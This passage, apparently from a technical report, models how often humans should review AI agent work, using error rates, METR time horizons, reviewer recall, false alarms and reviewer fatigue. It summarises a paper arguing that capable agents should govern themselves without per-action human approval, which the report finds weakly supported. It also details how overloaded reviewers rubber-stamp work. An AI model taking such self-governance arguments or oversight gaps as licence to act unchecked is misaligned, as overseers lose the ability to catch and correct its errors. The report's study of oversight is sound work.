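Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with one error every 100 hours, and half are hard, with one every 5 hours. The error rate is constant within each task. The agent completes 52% of ten-hour tasks (90% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones) and 42% of twenty-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant error rate, a 52% completion rate at ten hours would mean 27% at twenty. The hazard rate appears to fall only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy.

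Zhao showed more generally that whenever METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less, it can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or by a mixture of tasks whose hazard rates all rise as the work goes on. Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard rate within each task. A Weibull fit to that data gave a shape of 0.53, lower than any that Hamilton found for the leading models. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

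A mixture of hard and easy tasks also makes the conversion to μ misleading. In the example, the 50% horizon is 11.2 hours, which converts to a μ of 16 hours. The actual μ is a third of that for the hard tasks and six times that for the easy ones.

### What repeated runs reveal

Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations. In the example, both runs of a ten-hour task succeed 82% of the time if the task is easy, 2% if it is hard, and 42% overall. A single run of a twenty-hour task also succeeds 42% of the time. These two overall rates always match when the hazard rate is constant, because two ten-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one twenty-hour run.

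If risk rises during a task, the second half of a twenty-hour task is more dangerous than the first, and the single task that matches two ten-hour successes is shorter than twenty hours. If risk falls, the matching task is longer. Zhao measures the gap in doublings of task length. A gap of one doubling means a constant rate, less than one means a rising rate and more than one a falling rate. For a Weibull curve with shape k inside each task, the gap is 1/k:

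(e^(−Z(t/s)^k))² = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

Z is the difficulty of the task and s is a fixed scale. The left side is the chance that two runs of length t both succeed, and the right side is the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) · t succeeds. The relation holds for every Z, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimated gap ranged from 0.24 to 0.45 doublings in the older release and from 0.36 to 0.74 in the newer. GPT-5's gap in the newer release was 0.46 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.76), so it was about as likely to succeed twice on a ten-hour task as once on a 14-hour task.

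No model's interval lay wholly above one in any of the main analyses, so there was no sign of a falling hazard rate. Nine of the ten strongest models in the newer release had intervals wholly below one, which suggests a rising rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, leaving out those with estimated times, none of the ten had an interval wholly below one.

Runs that share a cause of failure, such as a faulty server, would make the rate appear to rise when it doesn't, so Zhao also did a comparison using only runs from different batches. In the older release, the five strongest models all still had intervals below one. The newer release had enough such runs for only five models, and three of them had intervals below one.

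Even if the value really is below one, the reason could be that mistakes compound, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such runs. The answer matters to reviewers because the formulas assume that two hours in the middle of a long task are as risky as any other two hours.

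A constant rate within each task is still a reasonable working assumption, because Hamilton's falling rate may come from mixing tasks, and Zhao's rising rate from the way difficulty grows with length. The evidence for differences between tasks is stronger. Zhao cites Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, and a fresh attempt at a failed task is often no more likely to succeed.

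### Failed tasks and harmful errors

METR records whether a task ended in success, while the review formulas require the rate of errors that spoil later work. These measures differ in several ways that don't all change μ in the same direction.

- An agent that makes a mistake, notices it and repairs it can still pass, so the horizon leaves out repaired errors, as μ should. But a reviewer who looks in the middle of a task may find a mistake that the agent would have repaired an hour later. Frequent reviews can therefore send back more work than the horizon predicts.
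- Some tasks are beyond the agent, and every attempt at them fails. These failures shorten the horizon, although no review interval would have prevented them. On tasks the agent can do, μ is longer than the horizon suggests.
- An automatic test may pass work that a person would reject. In that case μ is shorter than the horizon suggests.

The horizon also doesn't show when the first harmful error happened. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied give some idea of the timing. Half of the decisive faults occurred in the first 18% of the run. If errors occurred at a constant rate and the agent completed its tasks half the time, the median first error in a failed run would come 42% of the way through. A constant rate would give a median of 18% only if the runs were about 3.7 times as long as μ, and then 98% of all such runs would fail. So either those tasks were very hard for the agents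 or the errors cluster near the start, when an agent decides what the task is and how to approach it.

Estimating μ directly requires logs of successful runs as well as failed ones. Someone has to mark the first unrepaired harmful error in each failed run, add the work done before those errors to the full length of the clean runs, and divide by the number of errors marked. Suppose an agent does ten eight-hour runs, of which six are clean and four go wrong after 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours. The estimate is (48 + 14)/4, or 15.5 hours. Using only the failed runs would give 14/4, or 3.5 hours, which is far too low.

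### Error rates per step

Some experiments count wrong steps instead of failed tasks. If an agent takes n steps per hour of human work, gets a share ε of them wrong and repairs a share ρ of its mistakes, then

μ = 1/(n · ε · (1 − ρ))

In the most recent measurement, from *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of its arithmetic steps wrong. At 50 steps per hour with no repairs, that rate would give a μ of 24 minutes. A μ of 39 hours at the same pace would mean one harmful error in about 1,950 steps, which is roughly a hundred times lower.

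The two figures needn't conflict. A single slip in the arithmetic spoiled the rest of the chain, whereas in ordinary software work an agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. If repairs alone explained the difference, the agent would have to repair about 99% of its mistakes. The tasks are too different for this to be an estimate of ρ, but it shows why a raw error rate per step is little help in deciding how often to review. A useful study of agent logs would have to measure ε and ρ on the same work. Zhao suggests planting errors in tasks to see how often agents recover.

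### Lower success rates on real work

The tasks people give agents are usually less neatly specified than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents in AI research, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. With a μ of 39 hours, they would have completed about 93% of three-hour tasks. Assuming a constant rate, 46% implies a μ of 2.6 hours for two-hour tasks and 5.2 hours for four-hour tasks.

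Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If each task of either kind took three hours, μ would be about 13 hours for the checks and 2 hours for the coding.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives Naam's internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Dividing an 80% horizon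 by ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, gives μ, so these figures imply a μ of 72 minutes at OpenAI and 40 minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figures give a μ of several hours when calculated from the 46% figure and about one hour from the 80% horizon. The two estimates would agree if the error rate were constant and the same for all tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this difference, because hard tasks cause failures even when they are short. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, or too vague for any agent to satisfy the person who set them. Counting failures on those tasks as agent errors makes μ too short.

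μ may not be meaningful for work that depends on judgement, because such work can fall short without containing any single error that a reviewer could trace and undo. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and judged none of the results good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees.

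### The range for μ

The benchmark horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The benchmark had few very long tasks, and the model had come close to the top of the scale. METR (2026) corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

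The times humans take on the tasks are another weak point, and Faisal notes that most of those in METR's new suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated for the earlier data that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. For the μ of 39 hours, that gives a range of 17 to 90 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, so the trend is much better established than the horizon lengths.

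The estimate of μ also depends on which success rate is used. In Zhao's fits to the strongest models in METR's newer data, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the same holds for the models with 27-hour 50% horizons, their 80% horizons are between 2.7 and 6.8 hours, and μ is 12 to 31 hours. These values suit review intervals of a few hours better than 39 hours does, because they come from tasks of about that length.

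No conversion from success rate to μ is reliable for intervals of a few minutes. Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. If an agent completes 95% of tasks at both lengths, μ is 39 minutes when calculated from the 2-minute tasks and almost 10 hours when calculated from the 30-minute tasks.

| Evidence | Measured figure | Implied μ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 59 minutes at 50% success | 1.4 hours |
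| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 12 hours at 50% (5.3 to 66) | 17 hours (8 to 95) |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 27 hours at 50% | 39 hours |
| The same models, with Zhao's slopes | 2.7 to 6.8 hours at 80% | 12 to 31 hours |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | 2.6 to 5.2 hours |
| OpenAI's internal horizon | 16 minutes at 80% | 1.2 hours |
| Google's internal horizon | 9 minutes at 80% | 40 minutes |

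For well-specified software tasks with checkable results, μ is probably between 10 and 40 hours for the best public models, though it could be half or twice that. For research tasks as people actually delegate them, the evidence suggests 40 minutes to 5 hours. This lower range is the better starting point for ordinary work, which resembles OpenAI's delegated tasks more than METR's. Between 40 minutes and 40 hours, μ varies by a factor of 60, but the review interval varies by a factor of only about 8 because the formula takes the square root of μ.

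A team that already reviews an agent can replace these figures with its own. If reviewers check the work at interval W and find a harmful error in a share q of reviews, then μ = W/ln(1/(1 − q)). For example, if they review every two hours and find a harmful error in one review out of eight, μ is 15 hours. If they miss errors, their estimate of μ will be too high. After four reviews that find harmful errors, the estimate's standard error is about 50%, which is good enough because an error of that size in μ adds little to the overhead.

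## What a human review costs and how much it catches

Besides μ, the review formulas need V, the time one review takes. So far we have assumed that V is the same for every review and that reviewers make no mistakes. In practice, reviewers take longer when there is more to read, miss some errors and sometimes send back work that was fine.

### Fixed and proportional costs

Part of a review takes the same time however much the agent has done. The reviewer has to stop what they were doing, recall what the task was and open the files. Call this fixed part v0. The rest grows with the amount of work to read, by v1 hours per hour of agent work:

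V = v0 + v1W

With this V, the overhead under full redo becomes

overhead = (v0 + v1W)/W + W/μ = v0/W + v1 + W/μ

The middle term doesn't contain W, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The best interval and the overhead at that interval are

W = √(μv0) and overhead = v1 + 2√(v0/μ)

Only the fixed part of the review time affects how far apart reviews should be. Someone has to read all the work at least once, and the reading takes the same total time in one review as in ten, so no interval can bring the overhead below v1, the reading time per hour of work.

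In the earlier example, a person spends 15 minutes reviewing the work every two hours, and the agent makes one error every 16 hours. If the 15 minutes consist of 5 minutes to get back into the task and 5 minutes of reading for each hour of the agent's work, the best interval is 69 minutes, which lowers the overhead from 25% to 23%. Reading accounts for 8 percentage points of that 23%. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the overhead would fall to 13%, and reading would make up almost two-thirds of it.

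(Strictly, the reviewer has to read the redone work as well. To account for this, put v0/(1 + v1) in place of V in the exact formula for silent errors and multiply the total time by 1 + v1. In the example, this shortens the interval by about three minutes.)

A team can measure the fixed time per review (v0) and the added time per hour of work (v1) by timing reviews of different amounts of work. If two hours of work take 15 minutes to review and four hours take 25, v1 is 5 minutes per hour of work. That accounts for 10 minutes of the shorter review, and the remaining 5 minutes are v0.

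Some of what looks like reading time belongs in v0 rather than v1. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much of their review time each one takes. For changes written by AI, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback moved down. Running the code can take about as long after a small change as after a large one, so this shift probably adds more to v0 than to v1 and favours longer intervals. But the reviewers ranked the activities from memory, and the ranks don't show how many minutes each one took.

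Reading can also grow faster than the work, for instance when the reviewer has to check each new part against all the others. Adding a term v2W² to the cost of a review gives

W = √(v0/(v2 + 1/μ))

The extra term works like a higher error rate. If it adds 1.25 minutes for one hour of work and 5 minutes for two, the best interval in the example drops from 69 minutes to 60. Even an agent that never made an error should then stop every two hours, provided that somebody has to read all its work anyway, because long stretches are so slow to read. (A reviewer who rereads a growing draft from the beginning each time has a different problem, which calls for unequal gaps.)

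### Review times and review capacity

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines and each review could last up to ten minutes, so a reviewer who used all the time would read about 460 lines an hour. This rate is based on the experimenters' time limit, and some participants may have read faster.

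People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. When the code was complex, participants looked at passages labelled as AI-written for up to 60% longer. The length of their eye movements, which shows how finely someone reads, stayed about the same. So v1 depends partly on who the reviewer thinks did the work.

To convert lines of code into hours of work, we need to know how much code a person writes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. In early 2025, before that request, the average developer changed about 5,250 lines a month over 14 active days, or roughly 370 lines a day. At 460 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 48 minutes to read a day's work. If a working day is eight hours, v1 is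 about 10%.

This is a rough figure. Developers also spend time in meetings and on design, so an hour of coding produces more lines than the average, which makes v1 larger. A reviewer who knows the code well can read it faster, which makes v1 smaller. Most adults read ordinary prose at 200 to 300 words a minute, so a 3,000-word report takes 10 to 15 minutes to read. If the report took six hours to research and write, v1 is about 3% to 4%, but checking its sources could take much longer than reading it.

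At the same company, the amount of code to review grew faster than the number of reviewers. By April 2026, the average developer was changing 12,500 lines a month. At 460 lines an hour, reading one developer's output would have taken 27 hours a month, up from 11. Pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

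AI tools can help reviewers understand code, but they also add to what reviewers have to read. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that such tools remove the problem of having too much to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's automated reviewer, their maintainers went through about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

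### Waiting for a reviewer

A busy reviewer also makes the agent wait. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests written by AI waited about 15% longer for their first human review than others of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They then took about 20% longer to merge into the shared code. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment from a person took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. These times include coding and revisions, so the time spent waiting was shorter.

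If the agent sits idle for q hours until a reviewer is free, the wait adds to the fixed time per review, and the best interval becomes √(μ(V + q)). With a 15-minute review and an error every 16 hours of the agent's running time, a one-hour wait raises the best interval from 2 to 4.5 hours of running time and the overhead from 25% to 56%.

The agent can instead keep working while it waits for the review. When the reviewer finds an error, the agent loses W + q hours of work instead of W. This adds q/μ to the overhead and leaves the best interval at 2 hours. The overhead is 31%, slightly more than half of what it would be if the agent sat idle. This works only if the agent can undo the work it did while waiting.

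### Reviewers who miss errors

Recall, r, is the share of existing errors that a review catches. Suppose each review has the same chance r of catching an error, however many earlier reviews have missed it. On average, 1/r reviews pass before somebody notices the error, and the agent then has to go back to the last state that really was good. It loses W/r hours of work per error instead of W:

overhead = V/W + W/(rμ)

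which is lowest at

W = √(rμV), with an overhead of 2√(V/(rμ))

Halving the recall therefore has the same effect as halving μ. It makes the best interval 29% shorter and the overhead 41% larger.

Some errors also survive the last review. An error in the final stretch has one chance of being caught, an error in the stretch before it has two, and so on. Adding up the chances of escape gives (W/μ) · (1 − r)/r undetected errors per finished task. This number hardly depends on the task's length, because early errors almost never survive so many reviews.

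All of this assumes that an old error remains visible. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) makes the same assumption for automatic checks on supercomputers, because those checks look for an error's effects on the data and some computing always happens between one check and the next. An error that one check misses therefore either fades away or spreads, and the next check examines new data.

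A person who reads only the new work at each review has no second chance to find an old error unless it later causes a problem. Without a second chance, a share 1 − r of all errors survives, and the number of surviving errors grows with the length of the task. The table compares the two cases for a 40-hour task with 15-minute reviews and an error every 16 hours. The interval and overhead are for the case in which old errors stay visible.

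| Recall | Best interval | Overhead | Errors left if old errors stay visible | Errors left if each review covers only new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 hours | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 28% | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 35% | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.9 hours | 56% | 0.22 | 2.0 |

When reviews cover only new work, the interval that minimises the time spent on reviews and redone work is √(μV/r), so it gets longer as recall falls. A reviewer who misses more errors sends back less work, which is treated as a saving in the formula. The harm done by errors that reach the finished product is left out. If each of those errors takes L hours to fix, they add (1 − r)L/μ to the overhead, whatever the interval. So with a fixed recall, reducing the number of errors that escape requires better reviews or another look at old work, not more frequent reviews.

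A second review at the end is the simplest check to add. With 50% recall and old errors still visible, it would cut the errors left from 0.09 per task to 0.04. If the review takes 15 minutes, it saves time overall when an escaped error wastes more than about six hours. The second reviewer should preferably be someone else, since a person who misunderstood the task the first time will probably miss the same error again.

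Imperfect recall also makes it harder to know which saved state to return to. After a perfect review, the last accepted state is always good. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that are too small to notice at first but grow until a check is sure to catch them, after at most D steps of a calculation. The simplest scheme in the paper checks and saves every D − 1 steps and keeps the last two saves. A check that finds nothing proves only that the older save is good, because the newer one may contain an error that is still too small to detect. When a check finds an error, the program goes back to the older save.

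For an agent, this would mean treating the latest acceptance as provisional until the next review also finds nothing wrong. The scheme suits errors that eventually become noticeable, such as a faulty function that other code begins to call, but it can't help with errors that never do, which leave the result wrong.

### False alarms

Reviewers also reject good work. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share φ of the stretches that contain no error, and the agent redoes each one in full, the agent needs 1/(1 − φ) times as many attempts. The total time grows by this factor whatever the review interval, so the best interval doesn't change. A false-alarm rate of 10% makes the whole job 11% longer. In the example with 15-minute reviews, it raises the overhead, calculated with the exact formula, from 27% to 41%.

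As agents improve, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections. If an agent makes one error every 16 hours and is reviewed every two hours, about 12% of the two-hour stretches of work contain an error. A reviewer who catches all of them and also rejects 10% of the good stretches is wrong in 43% of rejections. If the agent makes one error every 160 hours, the same reviewer is wrong in 89% of rejections.

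Bautista-Gomez and colleagues proved a related result for computers. When errors are rare, the best schedule leaves out every quick check that raises false alarms, as long as a perfect check follows each stretch of work. Missed errors do less harm than false alarms because the perfect check finds them later.

Unlike those automatic checks, a person can look again before sending the work back. If each false alarm takes an hour of discussion instead of a full redo, a false-alarm rate of 10% adds 6 minutes to the average review, and the overhead rises from 27% to 33% instead of 41%. Asking the agent to explain a suspicious step is therefore usually worth the time, provided the reviewer checks the explanation against the files.

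There is little data on how often people reject good agent work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, so they wrongly reject at most 7%. But approving a single command takes much less judgement than reviewing two hours of work, so this limit may not apply to longer reviews.

### How attention changes with load

The formulas so far use a fixed recall, but in practice recall probably depends on how much a reviewer has to read and how often someone asks for a review. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it shows how closely people looked rather than how many errors they found. Khojah and colleagues, for example, planted faults in their files but told participants they would not be scored on finding them. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer looks at faulty code were associated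 with finding more of the bugs, which supports the common-sense view that hurried reviews catch less.

The clearest sign of overload comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. As the load per reviewer doubled, the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled and made up most of the extra load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

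A skipped review has a recall of zero. If recall is proportional to the share of changes that people review, it fell by about a quarter. If only reviews with comments catch errors, it fell by almost half. The recall formula then gives an overhead 14% to 36% larger for the same agent and review cost. The actual increase could be outside this range, since a reviewer can read carefully without commenting, and most comments on code are about its structure or documentation.

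Quality showed no visible decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Over the same period, the share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%, which may have made up for some of the lost human attention. He et al. take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no records of defects or outages, and developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the problem.

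Other projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations, which merged 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, AI-written or not. AI-written changes were typically 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This suggests that reviewers respond more to how many changes a person submits than to whether AI wrote them. At the company with 802 developers, AI-written pull requests were also about as likely as others to get a human review.

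In open-source projects, many changes are merged without anyone else looking at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing when there is any. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The person who directed the agent may well have checked its work before submitting it, but GitHub wouldn't record that, so these figures are better evidence of how often a second person reviews the work than of whether anyone checked it.

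The usual worry about permission requests is that people approve them out of habit. Anthropic describes fatigue from such requests as a problem. The 93% acceptance rate is consistent with that problem, but also with careful users and an agent whose requests are nearly always harmless. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to plant harmful requests or later audit what users approved.

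Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Experienced users seem to replace frequent routine approvals with fewer checks at moments they choose. That would make sense if each approval catches little, though the data don't include how many errors either method caught. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

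A simple model shows how fatigue can defeat frequent review. Suppose a reviewer has enough attention for one close review every W0 hours of agent work, and waves through any others without reading them. At an interval W shorter than W0, only a share W/W0 of reviews are close ones, so recall is

r = r0 · W/W0

where r0 is the recall of a close review. The average amount of work lost per error, W/r, is then W0/r0. It doesn't depend on W at all, so the extra reviews find errors no sooner.

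Suppose a reviewer can do one close review every two hours and catches every error in it. If each review takes 15 minutes and an error occurs every 16 hours, the overhead is 25%. If the reviewer has to review every hour, recall drops to 50%, the overhead rises to 37.5%, and an average of 0.06 errors per task survive, up from zero. If the reviews in which the reviewer doesn't read the work take almost no time, the overhead hardly rises, but errors still survive. The result is worse when each review covers only new work, because the reviewer then permanently misses half of all errors.

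If recall falls faster than the interval, more frequent reviews delay detection. For example, if halving the interval cuts recall to a quarter of its previous value, an error passes through four times as many reviews before it is caught. The reviews are half as far apart, so the agent loses twice as much work. No study here measures how steeply recall falls, but the reviewers who kept writing comments in about three reviews a month behaved much as the simple model predicts.

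Very long intervals can also reduce recall, if the reviewer has too much to read and skims. Suppose a reviewer catches everything in a short review but only half the errors in four hours of work, with recall falling as 1/(1 + W/4) for W hours of work. In the same example, the best interval drops from 2 hours to 1.5, where recall is 73%. The longest sensible interval therefore depends on how much a person can read carefully at once, and the shortest on how often they can pay close attention.

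A team can estimate its recall by having two people review the same work independently. If the second reviewer finds eight errors and the first found six of those eight, the first reviewer's recall is about 75%. The estimate tends to be too high, because both reviewers will find the obvious errors and may miss the subtle ones. Planting known errors avoids this problem, as long as the planted errors resemble those the agent makes.

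### Whether interruptions harm the agent

The formulas assume that reviews don't affect the agent's later work. *The Intervention Penalty* (2026) argues that frequent human checkpoints harm that work, and compares them to micromanagement. It expresses the harm as a mathematical penalty and explores the consequences in a simulation of AI coding. In the simulation, the frequency of human intervention appeared to be a stronger predictor of worse results than the remaining differences in the agents' ability. The paper concludes that sufficiently capable agents should govern themselves within a fixed structure, without human approval of each action.

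This kind of simulation shows what follows if interruptions carry a penalty, but not whether the penalty exists for real agents or how large it is. The comparison with human employees is weak support, because a person may resent being watched or lose their train of thought, while an agent's saved state can be unchanged by a pause. A review could more plausibly do harm if, for instance, the reviewer's comments were mistaken or took up space in the limited amount of text that the model can work with.

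Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interruptions may have helped, but it is at least as likely that people interrupted less because the agent had improved. To test whether interruptions affect success, an experiment would have to give the same agent the same tasks, randomly vary the number of pauses, and distinguish pauses without comments from pauses with good or bad advice.

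Even if interruptions do harm the agent's work, the best review interval may stay the same. Suppose each interruption has a 2% chance of spoiling the work done before the next review, and that review catches the damage. With longer intervals, this happens less often but destroys more work each time, so the job takes about 2% longer at any interval, just as it would with a 2% false-alarm rate. But if each interruption makes the agent more error-prone for the rest of the task, the best schedule has fewer reviews than the formula gives.

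## Review spacing and total overhead with current figures

The first schedules calculated from the formulas assume a constant hazard rate, a reviewer who catches every error, and a full redo of any stretch that fails its review. They measure agent work by the hours a skilled person would need to do it, and count one of those hours as equal to an hour of the reviewer's time.

### Intervals and overheads at current error rates

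Suppose a review takes 10 minutes. In March 2025 the best agent had a horizon of about one hour, which converts to a μ of 86.6 minutes. The exact formula gives

W = (√(10² + 4 × 86.6 × 10) − 10)/2 ≈ 25 minutes

and the total time per hour of useful work is e^(24.8/86.6) × (24.8 + 10)/24.8 = 1.87 hours, an overhead of 87%. At the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, μ is 39 hours. The best interval is then 2.5 hours and the overhead is 14%. If each review takes an hour instead of 10 minutes, the interval is 5.8 hours and the overhead 36%.

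The table extends this to the range of μ found earlier. Each cell gives the best interval, then the overhead.

| μ | Where the estimate comes from | 10-minute review | 30-minute review | 1-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Google's internal horizon | 16 min, 142% | 23 min, 309% | 27 min, 533% |
| 1.4 hours | 1-hour horizon (March 2025) | 25 min, 87% | 38 min, 178% | 48 min, 292% |
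| 5 hours | Delegated research tasks, upper end | 50 min, 42% | 81 min, 80% | 1.8 hours, 123% |
| 12 hours | 27-hour horizon, low estimate | 80 min, 26% | 2.2 hours, 47% | 3.0 hours, 71% |
| 39 hours | 27-hour horizon, direct conversion | 2.5 hours, 14% | 4.2 hours, 25% | 5.8 hours, 36% |

These review times cover only the fixed part of a review, v0, and exclude the time spent reading the work. If reading takes 10% as long as the work itself, the rough estimate for code, the 14% in the bottom row becomes 24%.

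The intervals are in hours of human work, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast finishes 2.5 hours of work in 30 minutes, so its reviewer has to do a 10-minute review every half hour. METR's hours are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who knows the code well would do the same work in less time, so a team that measures work in its own hours should use a shorter interval.

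In the bottom row, the reviewer spends about 4 minutes on reviews per hour of finished work, compared with about 32 minutes at the one-hour horizon. So under these assumptions, the best agents of early 2025 saved their reviewers a little under half the time the work would have taken by hand.

### Three policies for a 40-hour task

This example uses a task that would take a person a week, an agent with a μ of 39 hours, and 10-minute reviews. The table compares reviewing at the best spacing, reviewing once at the end, and reviewing after every small step (5 minutes of work).

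| Policy | Reviews if nothing goes wrong | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 2.5 hours | 16 | 45.5 hours |
| Review only at the end | 1 | 112 hours |
| Review every 5 minutes | 480 | 120 hours |

The agent has the same 36% chance of completing all 40 hours without an error under each policy, but the time lost to an error differs. With a review every 2.5 hours, an error means repeating one stretch of work and its review, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. The 45.5 hours consist of 40 hours of useful work, 2.7 hours of reviews and 2.8 hours of repeated work and reviews. About 97% of such tasks would finish within 51 hours.

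With one review at the end, an error means redoing the whole week's work. Tasks take 112 hours on average, but the time varies widely. About 36% finish after the first attempt, in just over 40 hours, while 26% need at least four attempts and take more than 160 hours. The comparison also makes this policy look better than it is, because it assumes that a reviewer can find any error in 40 hours of work in only 10 minutes.

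Reviewing every 5 minutes almost eliminates redone work, but the reviews alone take 80 hours. Reviews of such small steps would probably be shorter. If each took 2 minutes, the task would take 56 hours, still a third more than the 42 hours it would take with 2-minute reviews every 67 minutes.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviews. One review halfway through cuts the average from 112 hours to 67, and reviewing after every eight hours of work cuts it to 50. A team that can't manage sixteen reviews can do five instead and lose less than five hours.

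### How overhead grows with the length of the task

With reviews at a fixed interval, every stretch of work between reviews takes the same expected time, so a task twice as long takes twice as long to finish on average. With a single review at the end, a task of T hours takes (T + V) · e^(T/μ) hours on average. The factor e^(T/μ) is the average number of attempts, which doubles with every additional time horizon (here 27 hours) of task length.

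| Task length | Review every 2.5 hours | One review at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11.4 hours | 13.1 hours |
| 20 hours | 22.7 hours | 34 hours |
| 40 hours | 45.5 hours | 112 hours |
| 80 hours | 91 hours | 625 hours |
| 160 hours | 182 hours | 9,700 hours |

The arithmetic experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some direct evidence for the exponential growth. GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 1.05 attempts to complete one step, 1.21 for a stretch of four steps and 2.08 for a stretch of sixteen. The formula had predicted 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23.

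The growth applies only to work in which an early error spoils what comes later. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a task, counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If an agent gets one of those problems wrong, it has to redo only that problem, even if nobody reviews the work until the end.

For short tasks, a single review at the end is best. Adding a second review in the middle saves more time than it takes only if the task is longer than about √(2μV), which is 1.4 times the best interval. For an agent with a μ of 39 hours and 10-minute reviews, that is about 3.5 hours. The model of Zhou and colleagues gives the same pattern, although it rests on different assumptions about how people find and fix errors. Under that model, the best schedule for a 16-step image-editing task is a confirmation at nearly every step if the agent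 gets 70% of steps right or fewer, and a single one at the end if it gets 99% right.

### How overhead falls as horizons lengthen

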